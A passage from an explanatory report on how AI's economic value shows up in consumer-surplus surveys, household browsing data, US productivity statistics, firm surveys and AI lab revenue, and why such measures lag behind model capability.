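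The 2023 paper *GDP-B*, by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, used this method and found that Facebook added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to growth in US welfare, while improvements in smartphones added about 0.63 points. The estimated surplus from AI rose by $67 billion between July 2025 and July 2026, which is about 0.2 percent of a US GDP of roughly $31 trillion. If that estimate is right, AI contributed more in that year than Facebook did in a typical one, but much less than smartphones.

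Adding these values to GDP risks counting some benefits twice. A programmer who demands $500 to give up AI may be thinking of lost earnings from work that GDP already counts. Free goods can also overlap. Someone who uses a chatbot only on their phone would lose its benefits by giving up either one, so separate surveys about phones and chatbots would both count those benefits. Brynjolfsson's team allows for substitution within categories of digital goods, such as rival map apps, but not between categories.

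WTA also counts every use that people want to keep as a benefit. In his talk, Brynjolfsson cites research that attributes 31 percent of social media use to a lack of self-control. An AI user with a similar habit might demand a large payment to stop, even if stopping would leave them better off. Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out such addiction and any loss of expertise.

### Time saved at home

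Much free use of AI is for unpaid work such as planning a trip, applying for a job or helping a child with homework. GDP excludes this work whether or not AI speeds it up. Surveys ask people to guess how much AI helps them, but Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, looked for AI's effect in records of what people did on their home computers between 2021 and 2024.

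Comparing users with non-users directly would be misleading, because losing a job, for example, might lead someone to start using ChatGPT and, separately, to browse differently. The researchers therefore measured each household's exposure to ChatGPT by how much time it spent in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, on websites whose functions ChatGPT can perform, such as study aids. More exposed households were more likely to adopt ChatGPT later. The researchers estimated the effect of adoption by comparing more and less exposed households of similar age and income in the same area, across 42,886 households.

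AI adoption multiplied leisure browsing by about 4.5 and left time spent on productive websites unchanged. The leisure estimate is very imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.1 to 18 times.

Blank and colleagues estimated the gain in efficiency by comparing these changes in time with how people usually divide extra time online. To measure the usual division, they used rain, which keeps people at home. When rain raised total browsing by 1 percent, productive browsing rose by 0.93 percent and leisure browsing by 1.37 percent. By this pattern, a 4.5-fold increase in leisure browsing should have come with a nearly threefold increase in productive browsing. Since productive browsing barely changed, they infer that ChatGPT users were getting much more done in the same time. Their preferred estimates of the efficiency gain are 76 to 176 percent, compared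 with 25 to 56 percent in several studies of AI at work.

The researchers estimated the size of that gain with their model rather than by timing tasks. By the same estimates, total browsing on these computers more than tripled after adoption, and productive browsing did not shrink. The extra leisure time must therefore have come from activities the records don't cover, perhaps phone use, television or sleep.

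Other evidence in the study suggests that people use ChatGPT for household work. In the half-hours when households used it, they spent 80 percent of their browsing time on productive sites, about 25 percentage points more than similar households that never used it. After adopting ChatGPT, households also spent a smaller share of their browsing on search engines and news sites. These findings support the conclusion that ChatGPT helped with unpaid tasks, but not that it doubled anyone's efficiency.

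### Does the value follow capability?

Between March and July 2026, the average value per user fell slightly, even though AI companies released better models. One reason may be that new users valued AI less than existing users did. Suppose the 115.3 million people in the March headcount still valued AI at $124.50 a month, and about 12.6 million newcomers valued it at $71. The average would then have fallen without any existing user valuing AI less, and the July surplus would be $183 billion a year.

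The fall may also be noise. The implied fall is only about $5, and with a few hundred answers per offer, the mean is likely to have a sampling error of several dollars. Four months is also a short time for people to discover what a new model can do, and those on free versions may not have had access to the best models.

Even with perfect data, value could lag far behind capability. In the March survey, 83 percent of respondents used AI to look for information, but only 40 percent used it for technical help such as programming or data analysis. A large improvement in a model's mathematics adds little value for someone who mostly asks it for recipes. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) analysed randomised comparisons between pairs of models and found that the quality users perceive is strongly associated with benchmark performance. But users can prefer one model's answers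 to another's without valuing access to AI more highly.

Value per user can also rise without the models improving. In March, frequency of use was the strongest predictor of WTA, and the median was $37 higher for regular users than for infrequent users. People may therefore demand more to give up the same chatbot once they use it regularly.

The survey is least able to detect progress among the people who benefit most. It records someone who would need $600 to give up AI for a month as needing $500, and it would still record $500 if a better model raised that amount to $6,000.

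## Does AI show up in productivity statistics?

If AI makes people better at their jobs, output per hour should eventually rise faster. US output per hour rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. Economists spent much of 2026 debating whether AI contributed to the increase.

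### How statisticians compute productivity

The bureau calculates labour productivity by dividing an index of real output by an index of hours worked. Productivity growth is roughly output growth minus growth in hours, which in the latest year was 2.3 − 0.2 = 2.1 percent. Output here means GDP excluding farms, government, nonprofits and households, which leaves about 76 percent of the total. Hours come mainly from a monthly survey of employers.

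Labour productivity also rises when workers simply get more equipment. TFP allows for this by comparing output with labour and capital combined:

TFP growth ≈ output growth − (capital share × capital growth + labour share × labour growth)

In 2025 capital grew 2.7 percent and labour 1.1 percent, counting changes in workers' age and education as well as their hours. Together they grew 1.7 percent. Output grew 2.6 percent, which left 0.8 percent for TFP after rounding, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026). The same release splits labour productivity growth into its sources (in percentage points):

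| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More capital per hour worked | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Changes in the workforce | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| TFP | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Labour productivity growth | 3.0 | 2.2 |

None of these rows isolates AI. Redmond (2026), in *AI and the rise of software investment*, explains that the bureau captures AI use only implicitly, as part of the software businesses use in production. TFP is a residual, so it also includes economies of scale, shifts of resources between firms, and measurement errors.

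The figures also change after publication. The bureau first estimated productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 0.8 percent, then cut it to 0.3 percent, as Quartz (2026) reported. It later raised the second quarter from 1.4 to 2.1 percent, and all of 2025 from 2.1 to 2.3 percent. Economists at the bank BMO write that in most private-sector forecasts, generative AI adds 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year, so the 0.2-point revision to 2025 was about as large as the predicted effect.

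### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's estimate

How much should we expect to see? Most estimates rely on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If some tasks become cheaper, TFP rises by roughly the share of GDP those tasks account for, multiplied by the average cost saving on them:

TFP gain ≈ GDP share of affected tasks × average cost saving

If bookkeeping made up 2 percent of GDP and AI cut its cost by a quarter, total factor productivity would rise by 0.5 percent. This approximation works best for small changes in an economy whose markets work well.

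Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied a version of this theorem to ten years of AI progress. *AI Economics* (2026) splits the formula into four inputs, and Acemoglu's values for them were:

- **Task scope, 20 percent.** This is the share of US work, weighted by wages, that AI could do or substantially help with.
- **Feasibility, 23 percent.** This is the share of those tasks on which AI would pay for itself within ten years. The number comes from a study of computer vision, not language models.
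- **Labour share, 53.5 percent.** AI saves labour on a task but not the cost of the office or equipment, so only this part of the cost shrinks.
- **Labour saving, 27 percent.** This is the average of two early studies, one of which found a saving of about 40 percent and the other about 14 percent.

Multiplying these four figures gives 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.535 × 0.27 = 0.0066, a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over the whole decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowered the ten-year estimate to 0.53 percent, because the early studies covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

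Later evidence makes two of the inputs look low. The first two together imply that AI would affect 4.6 percent of work within ten years, but by early 2026, US workers were already using AI during 5.2 percent of their work hours. The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, since using AI doesn't necessarily save anything.

The labour saving may also be larger. In November 2025 Anthropic had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 of its conversations would have taken without AI, and the average saving was about 80 percent. This is probably too high for work in general. A model was judging its own usefulness, people bring it the tasks it is good at, and the estimate leaves out the time they spend checking the answers afterwards. The table keeps Acemoglu's labour share and changes the other inputs:

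| Case | Share of work affected | Labour saving | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Share of hours with AI in early 2026 | 5.2% | 27% | 0.8% |
| Saving estimated from Claude conversations | 4.6% | 80% | 2.0% |
| AI pays for itself on every task in scope | 20% | 27% | 2.9% |
| Both of the last two changes | 20% | 80% | 8.6% |

The estimate in the last row uses the same theorem, but would add about 0.8 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years, twelve times Acemoglu's figure. Anthropic's own estimate for labour productivity growth was 1.8 points a year, which it cut to roughly 1 point in January 2026 after allowing for tasks that Claude fails. Acemoglu's result is small because he expected firms to use AI profitably on only about one task in twenty, not because the theorem requires a small effect.

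The essay *contra acemoglu on ai*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu's formula omits the most important ways AI could raise productivity, which he dismisses in a sentence. The main one is AI's use in research, which the essay argues could double productivity growth. This omission is a serious problem for a ten-year forecast, but it matters less for explaining the data up to 2026, because a discovery raises productivity only after firms have turned it into something they make or use.

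### Trials on single tasks

The largest gains appear in studies of single tasks. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing assignments and let a random half of them use ChatGPT. Those with access took 40 percent less time, and graders rated their work higher. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The agents resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour. Novices gained much more, while the most skilled agents gained very little. Acemoglu's 27 percent is based on these two studies, using an earlier version of the second that put the gain at 14 percent.

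METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found the opposite in 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they were allowed to use AI, they took 19 percent longer. They had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The trial was small and used models from early 2025, but random assignment makes it good evidence about those developers and tools.

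METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, used newer tools. Ten of the original developers now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For 47 new recruits the estimate was 4 percent less, and that interval also included zero. However, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without it. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the trial likely understates the gain, and METR decided to change the design.

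Such trials respond more directly to capability than any other evidence in this section, because they compare similar people doing similar tasks with and without a given model. The shift from 19 percent slower to perhaps 18 percent faster within a year is what better coding tools should produce, although the developers had also had more practice. National economic data could hardly show such a change so quickly.

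### Workers' and firms' records

Saving workers time in a trial may not change what their company produces. In an experiment at 66 large firms, Dillon and colleagues (2025) gave a random selection of about 7,000 workers access to an AI assistant built into their email and office software. Workers who used it spent two fewer hours on email each week, but the researchers detected no change in the quantity or mix of tasks that people did.

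In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) looked for effects of AI chatbots on pay and hours in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations where chatbots can help a lot, including accountants, software developers and teachers. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to monthly records of each worker's earnings and hours. The researchers then compared how earnings changed after ChatGPT's launch for workers who adopted chatbots and similar workers who didn't. Comparing changes removes any earnings gap that existed before the launch, which matters because adopters already earned more.

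Two years after the launch, the average effect on earnings and hours was about zero, and the estimates rule out effects above 2 percent. The same was true for daily users and in each of the 11 occupations. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use didn't hire or pay differently from those that didn't. Early-career employment in these occupations did fall, as it has in the United States, but the firms that adopted AI did not cause the decline.

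This study can't settle whether AI raises productivity, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that it doesn't. Humlum and Vestergaard had financial data on firms only up to 2022, so they couldn't test whether adopters produced more. An earlier version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average time saving at 3 percent. If a third of that reached workers' pay, earnings would rise by 1 percent, which is too little for the later estimates to rule out. According to RFBerlin's research summary, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 85 percent of users spent the time they saved on other job tasks, which could raise output without changing anyone's hours. The study's most recent data are from December 2024, before coding agents became widely useful.

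Studies that measure firms' output find somewhat larger effects. Aldasoro and colleagues (2026) estimated from data on more than 12,000 European firms that adopting AI raises labour productivity by about 4 percent on average. Productive firms are more likely to adopt AI, so the researchers used adoption by similar US firms to separate cause from effect. Their definition of AI includes big-data analytics, so the 4 percent estimate isn't specific to chatbots or agents.

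### What firms report

Most executives report that AI has had little effect on their firms' productivity so far. For *Firm Data on AI*, central banks and universities asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 69 percent of the businesses used AI. More than 80 percent of the firms reported that AI had no effect on their productivity over the previous three years. On average, the firms expected AI to raise their productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

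McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37 percent of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, almost the same share as in the previous survey. AI can make a company more productive without raising its profit, because the company has to pay for the AI and may have to pass its savings on to customers if its rivals use the same tools. The share can also stay flat while the effect grows at companies that already had one.

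Other reports are more positive but harder to trust. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that executives who discuss productivity on earnings calls increasingly mention AI, but they have an incentive to impress investors. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed executives at typical US firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) and found that perceived gains were larger than measured ones. METR's developers also overestimated their own gains, so a manager's impression of a time saving is weak evidence without a record of output.

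### Why the gains shrink on the way up

Large time savings on individual tasks can produce only small gains in overall productivity, because just 5.2 percent of US work hours involve AI. If AI cut the time for the tasks that fill those hours by 40 percent, the whole workforce would save about 2.1 percent of its time. If half of the saved time went into extra output, output per hour would rise by at most 1 percent, or about 0.3 percentage points a year over the roughly three years since ChatGPT's launch.

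The actual effect could well be smaller, because researchers tend to run trials on tasks that suit AI. Some gains also cancel out between firms. If an advertising team uses AI to win customers from a competitor, its firm's sales rise and the competitor's fall, with little effect on the national total.

The economist Jason Furman, a former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, divides firms into three groups in an interview reported in Feng Difan's Yicai article *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026). He says perhaps 10 percent of firms have worked out how to use AI and gain a lot from it, while most haven't used it on a large scale. The rest, he says, have become less productive for now because they pay staff to experiment with AI before it adds to output. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

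### A small effect in noisy data

Even if AI added 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth, the gain would be nearly invisible in national figures because growth varies much more than that from year to year. TFP growth was 3.9 percent in 2021, −1.1 percent in 2022, 1.6 percent in 2023, 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025, according to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*. The pandemic and the recovery from it, rather than changes in technology, caused most of the swing from 2021 to 2022.

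Suppose that in calmer times, annual productivity growth varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Averaging over n years reduces this noise to 1/√n points. It would then take 100 years of data for an AI effect of 0.2 points a year to be twice as large as the noise, but only four years for an effect of 1 point. National productivity data could therefore confirm a very large AI effect within a few years, but failing to find a small effect is almost no evidence that it doesn't exist.

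### Investment in AI and output made with AI

AI can raise GDP without making anyone more productive, because building a data centre counts as investment. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) therefore distinguish investment-led growth from AI's effects on jobs and productivity, and see only limited signs of those effects in the aggregate data.

Even investment in AI adds less to GDP than the amount spent on it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that 75 percent of the extra spending goes on imports, mostly computers. If a company buys $100 of servers from abroad, investment rises by $100, net exports fall by $100, and GDP doesn't change. On that assumption, imports offset about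 1 percentage point of the 1.3.

Furman ran the rest through the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy, which also accounts for higher interest rates holding back other sectors such as housing. In the model, the data-centre boom raised the level of GDP by about 0.3 percent. Adding the rise in share prices, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, brought the total to 0.6 percent. Neither figure includes any productivity gain from using AI.

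Other estimates are much higher. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, credits AI-related investment with about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). An estimate that doesn't subtract imports can easily be four times as large as one that does. Furman's method is better for measuring how much the boom adds to US output, though he warns that it relies on a single model.

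Investment also raises measured labour productivity, because new servers increase the amount of capital per worker. It doesn't raise TFP in the same way, because statisticians count the servers as an input. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, a report for the San Francisco Fed, finds that business output per hour grew 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026. More capital and more intensive use of existing workers and equipment together contributed 1.3 points of that growth, nearly double their earlier contribution. TFP contributed 0.7 points, slightly more than the 0.5 points of 2005 to 2022 and far less than the 2 points of the 1996 to 2004 boom.

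### Does AI explain the recent pickup?

Erik Brynjolfsson, whose surveys of consumer surplus are discussed above, made one of the most confident claims that AI shows up in productivity statistics. In February 2026 he argued in the Financial Times that the gains from AI were becoming visible and that US productivity had grown about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade. The official figure for 2025 is now 2.3 percent, which is still good but lower than the 3.2 percent of 2024, when people used AI much less.

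Timing is the main problem for the view that AI caused the recent pickup in productivity growth. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), the economist Chad Syverson dates the pickup to mid-2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Its start fits better with the unusually high rates at which workers changed jobs and founded businesses as the pandemic eased. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the pickup mostly reflects earlier causes and that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far.

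But AI could have helped sustain growth that something else started. If so, productivity growth should have sped up most in the industries that use AI most. Syverson finds a positive correlation, but it is too weak to rule out chance. Leaving out retail, which became much more productive with little AI, more than doubles the correlation, but as Syverson admits, dropping an inconvenient industry is a dubious way to get a result. Li finds a bigger contribution from professional services, but not from information, finance or education, which are also among the heaviest users of AI. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a bulletin for the Kansas City Fed, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) find faster growth in industries with more AI adoption, but adoption explains little of the national change, most of which came from a few industries. The three comparisons use much the same government data, so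 they shouldn't count as independent tests.

Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, goes further than the other sceptics. He told Feng that TFP didn't drive productivity growth in 2024 or 2025 and had turned negative in 2026, so there had been no "AI miracle". The official figures contradict his claim about 2024, when TFP was the largest contributor. He also spoke in July, before the bureau revised second-quarter growth upwards and reported growth at an annual rate of 3.6 percent for the third quarter. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* makes a more defensible case that workers have become more productive because they have better tools, without the wider gains that TFP should capture.

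In the same Yicai article, Furman credits AI with perhaps half a percentage point of productivity growth in total since 2019. By Syverson's figures, productivity growth since mid-2022 has run about 0.7 points a year above its 2010s pace, or roughly 2.8 percent over four years. AI would then explain about a sixth of the pickup. Furman's estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits the firm surveys and calculations based on time savings better than either a very large effect or none.

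## How far do economic indicators trail capability, and why?

AI has had little effect on productivity so far, perhaps because it can't yet do much valuable work, or because it can but the benefits haven't arrived. To judge between these explanations, we need to know how long such benefits usually take. Anthropic's revenue trailed the capability of coding agents by about three months in early 2026, but American factories took several decades to benefit from electric motors.

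### Five stages of delay

A new capability shows up in national statistics only after a lab releases the model, someone turns it into a usable product, people adopt the product, firms change how they work, and statisticians publish the results.

A lab may hold back a finished model. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and called it too dangerous to release because it could find and exploit security flaws. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version that blocks security work (Willison, 2026, *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*). Three days later, US export controls effectively banned it. Customers got it back on July 1, twelve weeks after the Mythos announcement. The full delay was longer because Anthropic had finished training Mythos some time before announcing it.

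Turning a model into a product can take longer. More than two years passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and OpenAI reportedly earned only $28 million in 2022, according to You and Bye. But ChatGPT also ran on a better model than the original GPT-3, so part of the delay was due to improving the model, not just building a chat interface.

Individuals can adopt a good product very quickly. ChatGPT reportedly had 100 million users within two months (Epoch AI, *After the ChatGPT Moment*). Companies are slower. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*), Anthropic's chief executive estimated that start-ups adopt a new AI product many months before a large food company does.

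The last stage is usually short. Anthropic published its third-quarter revenue for 2026 about a month after the quarter ended, and in November the Bureau of Labor Statistics published productivity figures for the same quarter. But revisions follow for months, and careful studies take time. The Danish study of chatbots and earnings, for example, first appeared in 2025 and covered the period through 2024.

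| Stage | Dated case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Training to release | Claude Mythos announced, Fable 5 back on sale | More than 12 weeks |
| Release to usable product | GPT-3 to ChatGPT | More than 2 years |
| Product to adoption | ChatGPT's first 100 million users | 2 months |
| Adoption to reorganised work | Electric motors in US factories | About 3 decades |
| Changed output to published statistics | US productivity, third quarter of 2026 | 1 to 2 months, then revisions |

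A lab's own test scores don't depend on any of the five stages, which are release, product, adoption, changed habits and publication. A revenue run rate depends on the first three but hardly on publication, because a company can calculate it from last month's bills. Adoption surveys depend on the same three stages and take a few weeks to carry out. Willingness to accept also depends partly on changed habits. Productivity depends on all five stages. GDP can move early because of data-centre investment, but output made with the models shows up in it only after all five stages.

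The same lag hides more of a technology's current value when the technology improves quickly. If the value of the work AI could do triples every year, a measure that trails by L years shows 3^(−L) of the current value. That is 58 percent for a six-month lag and 11 percent for a two-year lag.

### Computers and Solow's paradox

Economists faced this problem earlier with computers. In the New York Times Book Review of July 12, 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (date from Reed College's *Case of the Day*). Businesses had bought a great many computers while productivity growth slowed. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that US labour productivity grew 3.4 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 but only 1.2 percent a year from 1979 to 1997.

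*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviewed the common explanations for why computers had not visibly raised productivity growth. One is that computers made up only a small share of GDP and of the capital stock. In standard growth accounting, if computers earned 1 percent of national income and their stock grew 20 percent a year, they would add only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. On this explanation, the statistics did not lag behind the effect of computers, because that effect was still small. AI may be in a similar position now, since workers use it in only about 5 percent of their hours.

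Another explanation is that economists measure output poorly in services, where firms used many of the computers. Computers may also have needed more time to raise productivity. US productivity growth did speed up in the mid-1990s, almost a decade after Solow's remark.

### Why electric motors took decades

The economic historian Paul David made the best-known case for patience by comparing computers with the electric motor. In a factory driven by steam or water, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand where the shafts ran, and the walls had to be strong enough to hold the shafts up. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), factories replaced this arrangement with motors on individual machines between 1880 and 1930.

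*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes an intermediate step in factory electrification called group drive. Factory owners added electric motors to their existing equipment, and each motor turned a section of shafting that powered a group of machines. This left the factory layout mostly unchanged. The larger gains came with unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter, single-storey factories, and change one department without stopping the whole plant.

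Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Electricity already supplied just over half of factory power in 1919. Productivity data alone would have made electricity look barely useful until then, even though someone who tracked only its adoption would have expected the gains much earlier.

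Factory owners delayed switching to electricity partly for financial reasons. Much of their old equipment still worked, so replacing it early would have lost them money, and the price of electricity fell substantially in real terms only after about 1914.

Labour costs mattered as well as factory layout. Once mass immigration from Europe had ended, the real hourly wages of industrial workers were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. David and Wright attribute the productivity boom to electrification and these labour-market changes together. They find that capital became more productive in the industries that electrified more, which supports a role for electric motors. But the lag might have been shorter if cheap power and expensive labour had come sooner, so three decades isn't a natural delay for every important technology.

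People can start using AI quickly because they already have the equipment. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that the World Wide Web spread rapidly because many homes and offices already had computers and modems. ChatGPT had the same advantage on a larger scale. But a firm may still need years to decide who checks the AI's work, which data it can access and which jobs to combine.

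### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson turned this pattern into a general theory in 2021. Fruits and Stout (2026) explain in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* that firms adopting a general-purpose technology have to train workers, redesign processes and write software. This work takes time and money but adds little to measured output, so productivity appears to stall or fall before it rises, forming a J-shaped curve.

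A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of output a year. In year 1 it buys an AI model and assigns 10 workers to redesign its procedures. In year 2 only 5 workers do this, and the other 95 are 5 percent more productive than at the start. In year 3 the redesign is complete, and all 100 workers are 15 percent more productive than at the start. The last column of the table adds the value of the new procedures, assuming that each worker on the redesign creates as much value as a colleague in ordinary production.

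| Year | Workers on redesign | Measured output per worker | Output per worker with new procedures counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 10 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 5 | $99,750 | $105,000 |
| 3 | 0 | $115,000 | $115,000 |

Measured productivity falls 10 percent in year 1, although the firm is creating as much value as before. In year 3, measured productivity rises 15.3 percent, while the fuller measure rises only 9.5 percent. Part of the measured jump comes from workers returning to ordinary production. Total factor productivity (TFP) can also look too high in year 3, because statisticians don't count the new procedures as capital and so attribute their benefits entirely to efficiency.

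The firm used the same model throughout, but anyone who inferred capability from measured productivity would conclude that the AI did harm in year 1 and improved greatly by year 3.

The J-curve theory can't explain every disappointing productivity figure, though. A steady amount of unmeasured investment lowers the level of measured productivity but not its growth rate. To hide one percentage point of productivity growth each year, that investment would have to rise by one percent of GDP each year. For the United States, that is an extra $310 billion every year, more than twice the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic. Unmeasured investment could easily hide a few tenths of a point, but hiding an AI boom would take an enormous reorganisation of work, which should be visible in firms' training budgets and staff time.

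Productivity would also be flat if AI had little to offer. Fruits and Stout accept that national data fit both explanations and that research hasn't settled which is right. Evidence from a case with a much shorter lag is therefore useful.

### Why coding agents were so fast

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025. By the end of March 2026, the company's revenue run rate had grown from $9 billion to more than $27 billion. Part of that growth was market share taken from OpenAI, but by You and Bye's figures the two companies' combined run rate also nearly doubled in the quarter, from $30 billion to about $55 billion.

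The growth started in the products that the new model improved most. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the run rate of Claude Code, its coding agent, had passed $2.5 billion and had more than doubled since the start of the year. Weekly users had doubled and business subscriptions had quadrupled. Claude Code therefore accounted for at least a quarter of the roughly $5 billion increase in the company's run rate over those six weeks. The full share from coding was probably larger, because other companies sell coding tools that run on Claude.

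The delay was short partly because Claude Code already existed. Anthropic had introduced it in February 2025, nine months before Opus 4.5, so the product came before the capability, the reverse of the usual order. Developers already knew how to install it and many firms had approved it, so they only had to switch to a better model.

*2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) describes the November models as incremental improvements that crossed "an invisible line" into being reliable enough for daily use. Before Opus 4.5, Willison had not used Claude Code every day, because correcting its mistakes cancelled out much of the benefit.

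A small calculation shows why a modest improvement can have such a large effect. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand. Briefing an agent and checking its work takes 10 minutes. When the agent fails, the developer spends 40 minutes finding and undoing its mistakes and then 60 minutes doing the task by hand. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the expected time is

10 + 100 × (1 − p) minutes

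If the agent succeeds 45 percent of the time, the task takes 65 minutes on average, so using the agent wastes time. At 55 percent, the task takes 55 minutes and the agent is worth using. Demand can rise from almost nothing to a great deal between those two rates. A sudden rise in revenue is therefore good evidence that a model has become reliable enough for some kind of work, but poor evidence of how much better it is than the previous one.

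Coding was also unusually ready for AI. A developer can try an agent without asking the rest of the company to change, and can often test its output in minutes. Patel points out in the interview that a codebase works as an external memory. The model can read at once much of what a new colleague would need months to learn, and few other jobs keep so much of their knowledge in writing.

Revenue also reacted quickly because most of Anthropic's customers pay by usage. If a developer ran twice as many tasks in January, that month's run rate included the extra tasks, whether or not the software they produced was useful.

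#### The lag among developers

Even experienced users took four to six weeks to start using better models for harder tasks. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, and Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* reports that developers first used better models for more tasks of the same difficulty. Weekly messages per user rose 44 percent. Over the whole period, simple requests rose 22 percent and complex requests rose 68 percent.

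Willison's account of the same months is similar. Developers experimented during the December holidays and were using the agents for real work by January.

The lag for hard tasks may have been longer than six weeks, because most of the growth in complex requests came in the study's last six weeks, which began at least seven weeks after the release of Opus 4.5. Cursor has a commercial interest in showing that better models lead to more use. Message counts also measure activity, not finished software.

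Anthropic's business customers spend much less outside coding. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that Claude Enterprise users who don't code average less than $75 a month each in spending. Their companies have already bought the product, and they can use the same models as the users who code. They may be slower to change how they work, or the models may be less able to do what they need.

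### Better models or wider use?

Revenue growth reflects both progress in AI and its diffusion. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* splits it into more users and more intense use, which only partly separates progress from diffusion. User growth is mostly diffusion, but someone may use a model more either because it has improved or because they have learned to use it well.

A technology's spread usually follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off as potential users run out. The researchers You and Bye ask whether each new level of AI capability starts its own S-curve. If a new level arrives every year and opens a market three times as large as the previous one, total revenue will roughly triple every year even though each curve levels off. If no new level arrives, growth will continue for a while and then fade.

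OpenAI's history fits this description. Its revenue grew more than tenfold after ChatGPT and GPT-4, then slowed to threefold growth in 2024. You and Bye think the surge from coding agents could slow in the same way unless AI passes another threshold, such as handling large projects or automating office work beyond coding.

This makes the timing of revenue growth hard to interpret. Fast growth in the months after a release may be the early part of one S-curve, and slow growth may fall between two. Only a long period without better models would show how much more demand the existing ones could fill, and labs have kept releasing better ones.

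### Slow organisations or missing abilities?

Writers on AI disagree about why it hasn't already changed most work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capability to keep improving quickly, but argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change limits AI's effects more than progress in capability does. Two of them made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

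Their main example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They treat such limits as open to change and want researchers to ask whether trials could be made faster. Until trials get faster, better models will produce more candidate drugs but not many more approved ones.

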